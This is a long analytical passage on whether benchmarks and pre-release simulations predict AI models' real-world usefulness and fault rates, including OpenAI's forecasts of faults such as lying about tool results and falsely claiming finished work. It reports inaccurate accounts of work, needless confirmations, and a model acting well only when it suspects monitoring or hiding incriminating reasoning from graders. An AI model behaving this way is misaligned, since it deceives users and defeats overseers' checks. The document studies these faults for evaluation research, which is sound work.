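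If the imaginary model suspected monitoring everywhere, its record would look as good as its test results. A forecast based on that record would be right while the suspicion lasted, but would fail wherever the model had reason to think that nobody was watching, for example on a customer's own servers, where the developer keeps no logs. Such strategic good behaviour is a reason to trust a clean record less when the possible harm is severe. A developer could look for it by changing what the model is told about logging and comparing its behaviour, but the model might recognise that as a test too.

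## Whether benchmark scores forecast useful work

Researchers have compared useful work with results from tests ranging from scoring models on stored data to giving them whole freelance projects. Hiring research suggests that the tests most like the job should forecast performance best, though only by a modest margin.

### Tests far from the job

Internet companies were comparing test scores with live results well before ChatGPT. By 2019 the travel site Booking.com was using about 150 machine-learning models for tasks such as recommending places to stay and judging whether a customer was planning a family trip. Its engineers scored each new version on stored data, then ran a randomised trial with live customers. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports the results of attempts to improve 23 of the models. The correlation between the gain in test score and the gain in the share of visitors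 who booked was −0.1.

With 23 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −.49 to .33, so the test may have had some value. Most of the new versions had also scored better than the old ones on stored data, which narrows the range of scores and so weakens a correlation. But the engineers could explain many of the disappointments. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked more, which was what the test measured, but the long list of near-identical hotels made them less likely to book. Some models had little left to gain, and others gave the same results as their predecessors so often that few customers saw any difference. A test of accuracy also doesn't measure speed. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) reports that making the site about 30% slower in an experiment lowered conversion rates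 by about 0.5%.

sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy* describes a 2026 case of the same problem at Pinterest. A new advertising model cut prediction errors on stored data by 20–45%, but in live use, advertisers' costs for the results they wanted stayed the same or rose slightly in key segments.

Chatbots add a further difficulty because the result also depends on the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or treating it at home. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any source they liked. Given the same cases without a user, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants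 using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

The participants' symptoms were fictional, and they used models from 2024. Newer models might ask better questions. The trial also tested only three models, which is too few to show whether users get better results from models with higher test scores. But it does show that a 95% score without a user can be a very poor estimate of the success rate with a user.

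*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 28 documented cases in education, healthcare and software, and calls benchmark success "often a weak proxy" for what deployment is meant to improve. It also warns against mistaking performance with AI help for lasting ability, since a student who completes programming exercises with an assistant may learn less and do worse without it. These cases cannot show how common such failures are, but only about half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any justification that they measure what they should.

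### Code that passes tests and code that people use

Coding benchmarks are closer to real work. Each task in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, starts from a bug report or change request in an open-source project. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), and the project's own automated tests determine whether it works. In a real project, maintainers also read each patch and decide whether to accept it.

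In one experiment, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. When the acceptance rate for human patches is scaled to 100%, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

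Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. A team that sends work back to the model should therefore get better results than these figures. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

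The 24-point gap differed somewhat between models, because GPT-5's patches had considerably more quality problems than those of Anthropic's models. This matters to a buyer comparing models, who could have ignored a uniform gap. The gap also seemed to grow by almost 10 points a year, but this trend was statistically weak, and it fell to about 4 points a year when the analysis included only models that had led the field at their release.

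Benchmarks also become less reliable over time. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because some of its tests rejected correct solutions and models might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. OpenAI explains that developers write a test to check a particular change, so it can reject other valid solutions. By July, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Any score above about 70% must include passes on broken tasks, and models may have passed some of those by remembering the published solution.

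Even accepted code is useful only if somebody releases it and others use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

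Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work that people still have to do, such as deciding what to build and checking it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can replace the other only to a small extent. A standard formula with that elasticity, if the two kinds of effort matter equally, is

output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

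where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human one, both starting at 1. Raising A to 2.8, the equivalent of a 180% increase, raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited A would raise it by no more than 26%. This is a simplified example, but it shows why two models with very different coding scores could produce nearly the same number of releases.

The study compares developers with and without AI tools but doesn't relate any model's benchmark score to its users' output. Developers who adopted the tools may also have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. The study can still help a buyer decide which outcome to ask about, because a benchmark may be a poor predictor of releases even if it predicts code changes well.

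### Rankings in an agent competition

Buyers often care only about which system comes first. A 2025 competition in industrial maintenance gives some evidence on whether such rankings last. Teams entered AI agents, programs in which a model plans a task and carries it out with tools. The agents had to diagnose faults in equipment such as chillers, predict failures and write work orders. All used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition ranked the instructions and software that teams added to it.

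*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares teams' public and hidden ranks in a competition with a planning track and an execution track. Teams could enter either track or both, and they saw their scores on 11 public scenarios. Of the 149 teams that registered, only 24 scored above zero on these. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving other types of equipment. The correlation between public and hidden ranks was .69 for the 20 planning entries and −.13 for the 13 execution entries. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance".

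The execution data cannot support that conclusion. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) give an interval of roughly −.64 to .45 for the same correlation and call the result "suggestive only". The 13 teams had only five different public scores, because each scenario was worth about 9 points. The public leader's apparent collapse on the hidden set was a difference of three scenarios, from the equivalent of 8 out of 11 passed to 5 out of 11.

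Chance could hide a strong relationship in a test this short. If a team succeeds 55% of the time, luck gives its score on 11 scenarios a standard deviation of about 15 points. Suppose the teams' true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is plausible when everyone uses the same model. The reliability of the score is then 8² / (8² + 15²), or about .22. Two tests this short would correlate only about .22 on average even if they measured the same ability, and 13 entries are far too few to distinguish .22 from −.13.

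The planning result is firmer. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of .69 with 20 entries runs from about .36 to .87, so the public ranking carried over to some extent. The planning scores still fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden scenarios. Some of this fall was probably because luck had raised the public scores, since the organisers had chosen each team's best result from as many as 50 attempts. The public test also failed to separate the top entries. An entry practically identical to the organisers' starter code tied for first place on the planning leaderboard.

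The overall winner depended partly on the scoring formula. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. A buyer should treat the top few places in such a contest as a tie.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses the competition as evidence that overall scores do not predict what an operator would see in deployment, but the hidden phase did not test deployment. The agents worked in the same controlled software environment, and no operators used their advice to repair equipment. A correlation between public and hidden test scores shows whether success carries over to new questions of the same kind. It does not show how agents would handle problems that both tests leave out, such as an engineer who describes the fault wrongly or a sensor that has been unplugged for a month.

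### Tests made of real work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a work sample in the full sense that hiring researchers use. AI agents receive the client's brief and files for 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

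With about 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is around 6 points either way, so chance in the choice of projects does not explain a 20-point lead. The index also avoids the main weakness of the coding benchmarks, because people judge the whole result. It still leaves out most of what happens between a freelancer and a client, who may change the brief halfway through or ask for a second draft. Its tasks closely resemble paid work, which is a good reason to expect its scores to predict useful work, but nobody has shown that models with higher scores go on to earn more from real clients.

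OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses data from real work instead. OpenAI's researchers hand tasks to coding agents, and the company estimates how often the agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Task | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
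|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23 | 46 |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13 | 35 |

These figures are a track record, and they show how quickly one can go out of date. A forecast for October based on the March rates would have been too low by half for the shorter tasks and by nearly two thirds for the longer ones. Better models are a likely reason, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, and the figures don't separate the two. A forecaster could have predicted an improvement from the rise in benchmark scores over the same months. We don't know whether the scores would also have predicted its size, because nobody has published such a forecast alongside these results.

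Success rates also depend on what counts as success. Fortune (2026) says that in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI notes that the report's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Success rates also leave out cost. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

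### The general factor

The best argument for benchmarks is that models which do well on one usually do well on others. Statisticians call the shared part of such scores a general factor. Psychologists found one in human ability tests more than a century ago, and it explains why an arithmetic test can help predict how well somebody learns a clerical job. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation in language models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. If the same factor influences performance at work, even a test that looks nothing like the job will help predict how well a model does it.

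Models can also keep roughly the same ranking when their scores fall. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original method. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but those that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. A customer could have relied on the old scores to choose the best model, but not to estimate its error rate.

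Large differences between model generations show up in work as well as in benchmark scores. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks doubled in seven months. A firm choosing between a current model and one from two years ago could probably pick the better one using almost any respectable benchmark.

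Most firms choose between models of the same generation with similar scores, which is harder. The general factor helps less here, because much of it reflects the difference between small or old models and large or new ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis of agents on six benchmarks, in which rankings on different benchmarks correlated at .32 to .85. At .32, the best agent on one benchmark may be ordinary on another.

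A strong general factor also limits what a buyer gains from more benchmarks. Suppose each benchmark correlates .90 with the general factor, and usefulness in a particular job correlates .60 with it. If the benchmarks have nothing else in common with each other or with the job, one benchmark correlates .54 with usefulness and explains 29% of the variation in it. Two benchmarks correlate .81 with each other and together explain 32%. Adding more benchmarks of this kind could never raise the figure above 36%, because the rest of the variation depends on things they don't measure. A single work sample that measured some of those things could add more than another ten general tests.

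### An average score for uneven ability

A model's general ability can be high while its performance on particular tasks varies widely. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses an economic model to work out what this unevenness does to benchmark scores. A benchmark averages over its own mixture of tasks, and each organisation has a different mixture. If bᵢ is the share of task i in the benchmark, wᵢ its share of the organisation's work, and Lᵢ the model's failure rate on it, then

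failure rate in use − failure rate on the benchmark = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ)·Lᵢ

The sum is positive when the organisation does more of the tasks that the model handles badly. Gans concludes that the gap between benchmark and deployment is a predictable result of the organisation's workload. Averaging over more benchmark questions would not remove the gap.

Results from OpenAI's research agents show how much the mix of tasks could affect failure rates. In October, the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A benchmark split equally between the two would give a failure rate of 48%. The agents would fail 64% of the time for a team that spends four fifths of its time on serving code, and 32% of the time for a team that spends four fifths of its time monitoring training runs.

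A model can therefore have a better average score but be worse for a particular team. Suppose a rival fails on 40% of monitoring tasks and 50% of serving-code tasks. Its average failure rate of 45% would beat that of OpenAI's agents on the benchmark. But it would fail on 42% of the monitoring team's work, so that team would be worse off with it.

Gans recommends that developers publish performance by type of task, so that customers can reweight the scores to match their own work. The same reasoning helps a firm decide whether to study its workload before buying and which outputs to check afterwards. A firm that already uses a model can get much of the information about its workload from the model's track record, which reflects the firm's own mix of tasks. When a new model is released, the firm can weight its score on each type of task by that type's share of the old record. The benchmark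 then adds to what the track record shows, provided that the scores for each type forecast real work of that type.

Scores for individual types of task are noisier than the overall score because each is based on fewer questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the developer divides the questions equally among ten types of task, the margin for each type is about 14 points. Few benchmarks are long enough for customers to rely on small differences within one type.

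### Correlations and increments

None of these studies estimated a benchmark's incremental validity over a track record. They measured several other things.

| Evidence | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com's models | Gains on stored data with gains in live use | Correlation |
| Medical trial | Models alone with people using them | Difference in success rates |
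| Maintainers' reviews | Automated tests with human acceptance | Difference in success rates |
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers with and without AI tools | Effect on output |
| Agent competition | Public ranks with hidden ranks | Correlation between two tests |
| Remote Labor Index | AI results with professionals' results | Test scores only |
| OpenAI's research tasks | March with October | Track record only |

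Booking.com came closest to testing whether benchmarks add to a deployment record, because it compared every new version with a model that customers were already using. A forecaster with only the old model's record would expect the new one to do equally well, so the error in that forecast is the change in live results. The correlation of −.1 therefore means that the test predicted almost none of that error. Even a correlation of .33, the top of the 95% interval, would explain only 11% of the variation in those changes. But these were small revisions to recommendation systems in a mature product, and a new generation of language model is a much larger change.

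In both the medical trial and the maintainers' reviews, success rates on a test were much higher than success rates in practice. But if every model's benchmark score were twice its real success rate, the scores would still rank the models correctly, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether a score would add predictive value beyond a track record.

A proper study would need more models than most researchers have. Suppose the track record explains 25% of the variation in usefulness. If a benchmark explains another 12.4 percentage points, a study needs about 40 models for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. If it explains only another 1.6 points, the study needs about 370. A large company could collect enough cases sooner by treating each type of task as a separate case whenever it replaces a model, although results for the same model would not be fully independent.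 It would have to record the old model's success rate on each type of task and the new model's benchmark score before the change, then count the new model's successes afterwards.

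## A direct comparison of tests with the previous model's record

OpenAI has come close to running such a study for misbehaviour. In the June 2026 paper on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues treated 20 kinds of fault as separate cases. For each, they measured how often it occurred in an old model, forecast the rate for the model's successor, and counted occurrences after the successor's release. The models were the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. One of the rival forecasts was the old model's rate, so the data show how much a test improves on the record at predicting how often a known fault will occur.

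### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation has five steps. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit searches these answers for faults that nobody has listed yet. Next, a grading model counts the known faults, and the share of answers containing each one becomes the forecast. After release, the same grading model checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

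The simulation is a work sample taken from the job itself, as if a firm gave an applicant last month's customer letters and marked the replies. Its questions come from the old model's users, so it already uses part of the track record. Comparing it with the old rates shows what a forecaster gains by also seeing how the new model answers the same users.

The simulation replaces only one answer in each conversation, so it can't show how users would have responded to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic because the study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people using the models through the API or the coding tool Codex.

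### Twenty faults and three forecasts

Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI prohibits or treats as unsafe, such as harassment, sexual content, help with violent crime, and answers that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results, claiming to have finished work that the model has not done, or presenting something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise. One of the nine covers reasoning in which the model states that it is being evaluated, which is more a warning sign than a fault.

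The previous-rate baseline is the simplest forecast. It uses only the old model's record and predicts that the new model will commit each fault at the same rate. The second forecast is the simulated rate.

The third uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses these tests in its published safety reports and in launch decisions. Failure rates on them are far higher than in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. GPT-5.2 failed 19% of the harassment prompts, for instance, but produced harassment in only 56 of every 100,000 real answers. The researchers therefore had to convert test results into real rates. For each category they fitted the line

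log q = α·log x + β

where x is the failure rate on the test and q is the rate in real use. They fitted α and β to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's test result to forecast its real rate. Three points are very few for fitting two numbers. Challenging Prompts also cover only nine of the content categories.

### How the researchers scored the forecasts

If p is the forecast rate and q the share of real answers with the fault, the score for one category is

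loss = −[q·ln p + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when the forecast p equals the true rate q. For rare faults, a wrong forecast adds about p − q + q·ln(q/p) to the loss. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the forecast is 20, the extra loss is 3.1 per 100,000. If the true rate is 200 and the forecast is 400, the extra loss is 61. Both forecasts are twice the true rate, but the error on the more common fault adds twenty times as much loss.

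This rule works well for predicting the total number of faults, but less well for a safety team if the rare faults are the serious ones. Williams and colleagues also report the factor by which each forecast was wrong, a measure that counts a doubling equally in rare and common categories.

They used a sign-flip test to judge whether a difference in average loss could be due to chance. If two methods were equally good, each category would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test reverses the sign of the difference in every possible combination of categories and counts how many combinations favour the simulation at least as much as the real data do. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of them did so in the final comparison with Challenging Prompts, so p = .047.

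### The result for GPT-5.4

Simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline overall. It had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = .66). The table below shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Simulation of GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
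| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely claiming to have completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The overall comparison depends on a few categories. Simulation gained a great deal by predicting that lying about tools would triple, and lost about as much on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have had a lower total loss than the old rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing identifying details from conversations may cause false alarms in that category, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the grading model is known to be less precise there. The result is therefore weak evidence that simulation is worse than the old rates, and it doesn't support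 the claim that simulation is better.

The two methods had nearly equal median errors, calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4: 1.47-fold for simulation and 1.53-fold for the previous model's rates.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories in which a rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold. Simulation's forecast was closer to the actual new rate than the old rate was in 8 of these 11 categories, and in 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a safety team, but selecting for them favours simulation, because the previous-rate baseline always forecasts no change and so does worst in the categories that changed most.

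Before a release, a team can see which changes the simulation predicts, but not which rates will actually change. In the published figures for this release, the simulated rate differed from the old rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. The simulated rate was closer to the actual rate for four of them, which were lying about tools, needless confirmations, violent wrongdoing and evaluation awareness. The old rate was closer for harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking and claims of real-world experience.

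### Changes to the plan after release

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later found two errors in the comparison, both of which had favoured simulation. They had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts wrongly, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

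| Version | Better than old rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 | .64 | 7 of 9 | .13 |
| April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | .20 | 8 of 9 | .006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 11 of 20 | .66 | 6 of 9 | .047 |

Simulation did not significantly beat the old rates in any version. The result against Challenging Prompts varied much more, and it was not significant at the .05 level for the forecasts made before the release. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final p-value of .047 as confirmatory, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. A better test would use a new release, with the method and the comparison fixed in advance.

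### How much simulation adds to the old rates

The paper doesn't report incremental validity, so the estimates below are a new calculation from its tables. The calculation applies the formula for two predictors to the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, using the logarithm of each rate so that a doubling counts equally for common and rare faults.

| Forecast | Variation explained, all 20 faults (%) | Variation explained without calculator hacking (%) |
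|---|---|---|
| Old rates alone | 76 | 78 |
| Simulation alone | 77 | 90 |
| Both together | 80 | 90 |

Across all 20 categories, simulation adds about 4 percentage points to what the old rates explain. That gain is small, and a column of random numbers would add 1.4 points on average. Without calculator hacking, the worst miss, simulation adds 12 points and the old rates add almost nothing to simulation. But a forecaster could not have known in March to leave that category out, so the 12 points are better read as an estimate of what simulation might add if OpenAI fixed the problem behind that miss.

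The calculation also favors simulation because it uses the outcomes themselves to correct the forecasts, which were too low by a factor of about 1.5 on average. A forecaster would have had to estimate this correction from earlier releases.

### Why levels and changes give different answers

Fault rates for GPT-5.4 range from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, an almost 150-fold difference. Most faults that were common in GPT-5.2 were still common in GPT-5.4, so the old rates explain most of this variation without any testing. But they can't show whether a particular fault became more common in the new model.

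Forecasts can correlate very highly with real rates and still add little to the previous model's record. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of .91 between forecast and real rates, on the log scale, over 60 forecasts for three releases. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates alone correlate .87 with the real ones. Much of the .91 therefore reflects stable differences between categories, which the record already contained.

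The previous-rate baseline misses any change from one model to the next. The paper gives predicted and actual changes for 27 cases, covering nine content categories over three releases. On the log scale, predicted and actual changes correlate at .60, so the predictions account for about 36% of the variation in the actual changes.

Extremist content could have distorted this correlation because its rates were close to zero. They rose 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, but that increase involved very few answers. Without the three extremism cases, the correlation falls only to .54, equivalent to 29% of the variation. The usual 95% interval is then about .18 to .77, which is too narrow because the same categories recur at each release. Simulation probably contains information about change that the record lacks, but these data don't allow a precise estimate of how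 much.

These predicted changes come from comparing one simulation with another, which removes some of the method's errors. Williams and colleagues found 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 when they simulated GPT-5.2, against 56.0 in real use. Their forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 looked like a large fall from 56.0 only because the simulations underestimated harassment in both models. A forecaster could instead multiply the old real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates, which gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4. The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4.

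This combined forecast is more accurate than the old rate alone in 18 of 27 cases. If each were equally likely to be closer, a result at least this good would occur about one time in sixteen. The combined forecast also reduces total squared error on the log scale by about a quarter. OpenAI has since adopted the same kind of comparison. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it simulated both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and reported the difference.

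### What Challenging Prompts added

Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in the nine shared categories, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported these results as 92% and 54%, but omitted the previous-rate baseline. That baseline always forecasts no change, so it can't predict a direction, and the percentages don't show how simulation compares with the previous model's record.

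Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any of those prompts, so the test showed a tie each time, which the researchers counted as a wrong prediction. A test that every model passes is useless for predicting change. But in the other categories, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller difference than the overall 92% against 54%.

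Combining the paper's two sets of losses shows that Challenging Prompts predicted actual rates less accurately than the old rates did in five of the nine categories, and much less accurately overall. Nearly all of the difference came from three categories where the forecasts were much too low: non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, much closer to the old rate of 13.3.

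The prompts still contained useful information. In the 23 cases where neither model had a perfect score, changes in the failure rate on Challenging Prompts had a correlation of .59 with changes in real use. The correlation for simulation was .54. Leaving out the largest change reduces these to .46 and .50, which reverses their order, so there is no sign that either method was better at predicting relative changes in these categories.

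The failure therefore seems to come mainly from converting test results into rates. A forecaster could instead start from the previous model's real rate and use Challenging Prompts to adjust it modestly up or down, without relying on a line fitted to three models. This method would need to be tested on another release. Simulation still has practical advantages, because it produces a rate directly, covers all 20 categories and can find faults that nobody has written a test for.

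### Calculator hacking and the simulation's errors

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. For GPT-5.4, simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The problem had tripled, while a team relying on the forecast would have thought it was nearly gone.

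To separate two possible causes of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time using conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users' requests then matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated conditions or from sampling noise. The researchers measured the effect of changes in what users asked by comparing this simulation with the earlier one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations.

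Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. If those conditions had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by only about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that a different system generated the answers than the one that served real users, and they say they have since addressed this. If they are right, simulation may add more predictive value to the previous model's record in future than it did for GPT-5.4.

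The audit for new kinds of fault found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers set their detection threshold at roughly 3 cases per 100,000 and assumed that the audit would detect any fault that occurred at least ten times. They have limited evidence for that assumption because they could check it on only one new fault, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

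### Drift while a model is in service

A model's rate of misbehaviour can change while customers are using it. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent models. Above the 75th percentile, the shifts between models were larger. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions while they were deployed, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of the variation within a deployment.

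This complicates the previous-rate baseline, because a model has no single previous rate. The sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, and the measurement of GPT-5.4 began 40 days later, on 12 March. Conversations from late February might have made a better baseline. They might also have improved the simulation, and the researchers now think they should have favoured recent conversations over a longer sample. A fair comparison would give both methods the same recent data.

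### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the grading model, which was a version of GPT-5, and only OpenAI can see the conversations. The same grading model produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any behavior it misses is missing from both. If it detects half of all lies, a forecast of 100 will match a count of 100 even though the true figure is 200.

Shared blind spots distort the comparison with the old rates less, because those rates came from the same kind of grading. The comparison is less reliable if the new model's faults are harder to recognise. Graders of misaligned behaviour often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. A measured fall in dishonesty could therefore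 partly reflect less revealing reasoning.

The researchers published a failed main hypothesis, a 21-fold error and two mistakes that had favoured their own method, which gives some reason to trust the paper. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis, but an independent auditor with access to a sample of the conversations could check the grading against human judgement.

### A public substitute for private conversations

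WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to the models and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

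An outside auditor may find this useful if the developer publishes nothing about the old model. If the developer did publish the old model's rates, those might be more useful. As predictions for GPT-5.4, the old rates were off by a factor of about 1.8 on average (geometric mean), although that figure covers only one release and isn't strictly comparable with the average for WildChat.

Old chats are a particularly poor guide to newer kinds of work. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined six faults closely tied to tools and longer tasks. Their forecasts for these faults were off by a factor about 37 times larger than the factor for other categories. Most of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

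Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as judge. Anthropic researchers had assessed 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings of those 11 correlated at .97. Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order. The agreement doesn't establish that either ranking predicts real use. Both may mostly reflect general model quality, much as one simulation of office work can predict results on another without predicting performance in the job.

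### Later forecasts and agents with tools

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI published forecast rates from a simulation method it called experimental. Checking them against real use would have provided a second direct comparison, but by July OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check infeasible. In April it had forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.5. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant change from GPT-5.5 in that category, so most of the drop probably reflects a change in measurement. To learn from its forecasts, a developer needs to keep an old version of the method running long enough to score them.

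The July version reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates more closely, with a median error of 1.2-fold for prohibited content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure how well OpenAI could simulate a model already in use, rather than how well it could forecast a new model's rates.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model delete files or send messages on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies, with access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and records of past replies. A third model was then given pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information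 and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

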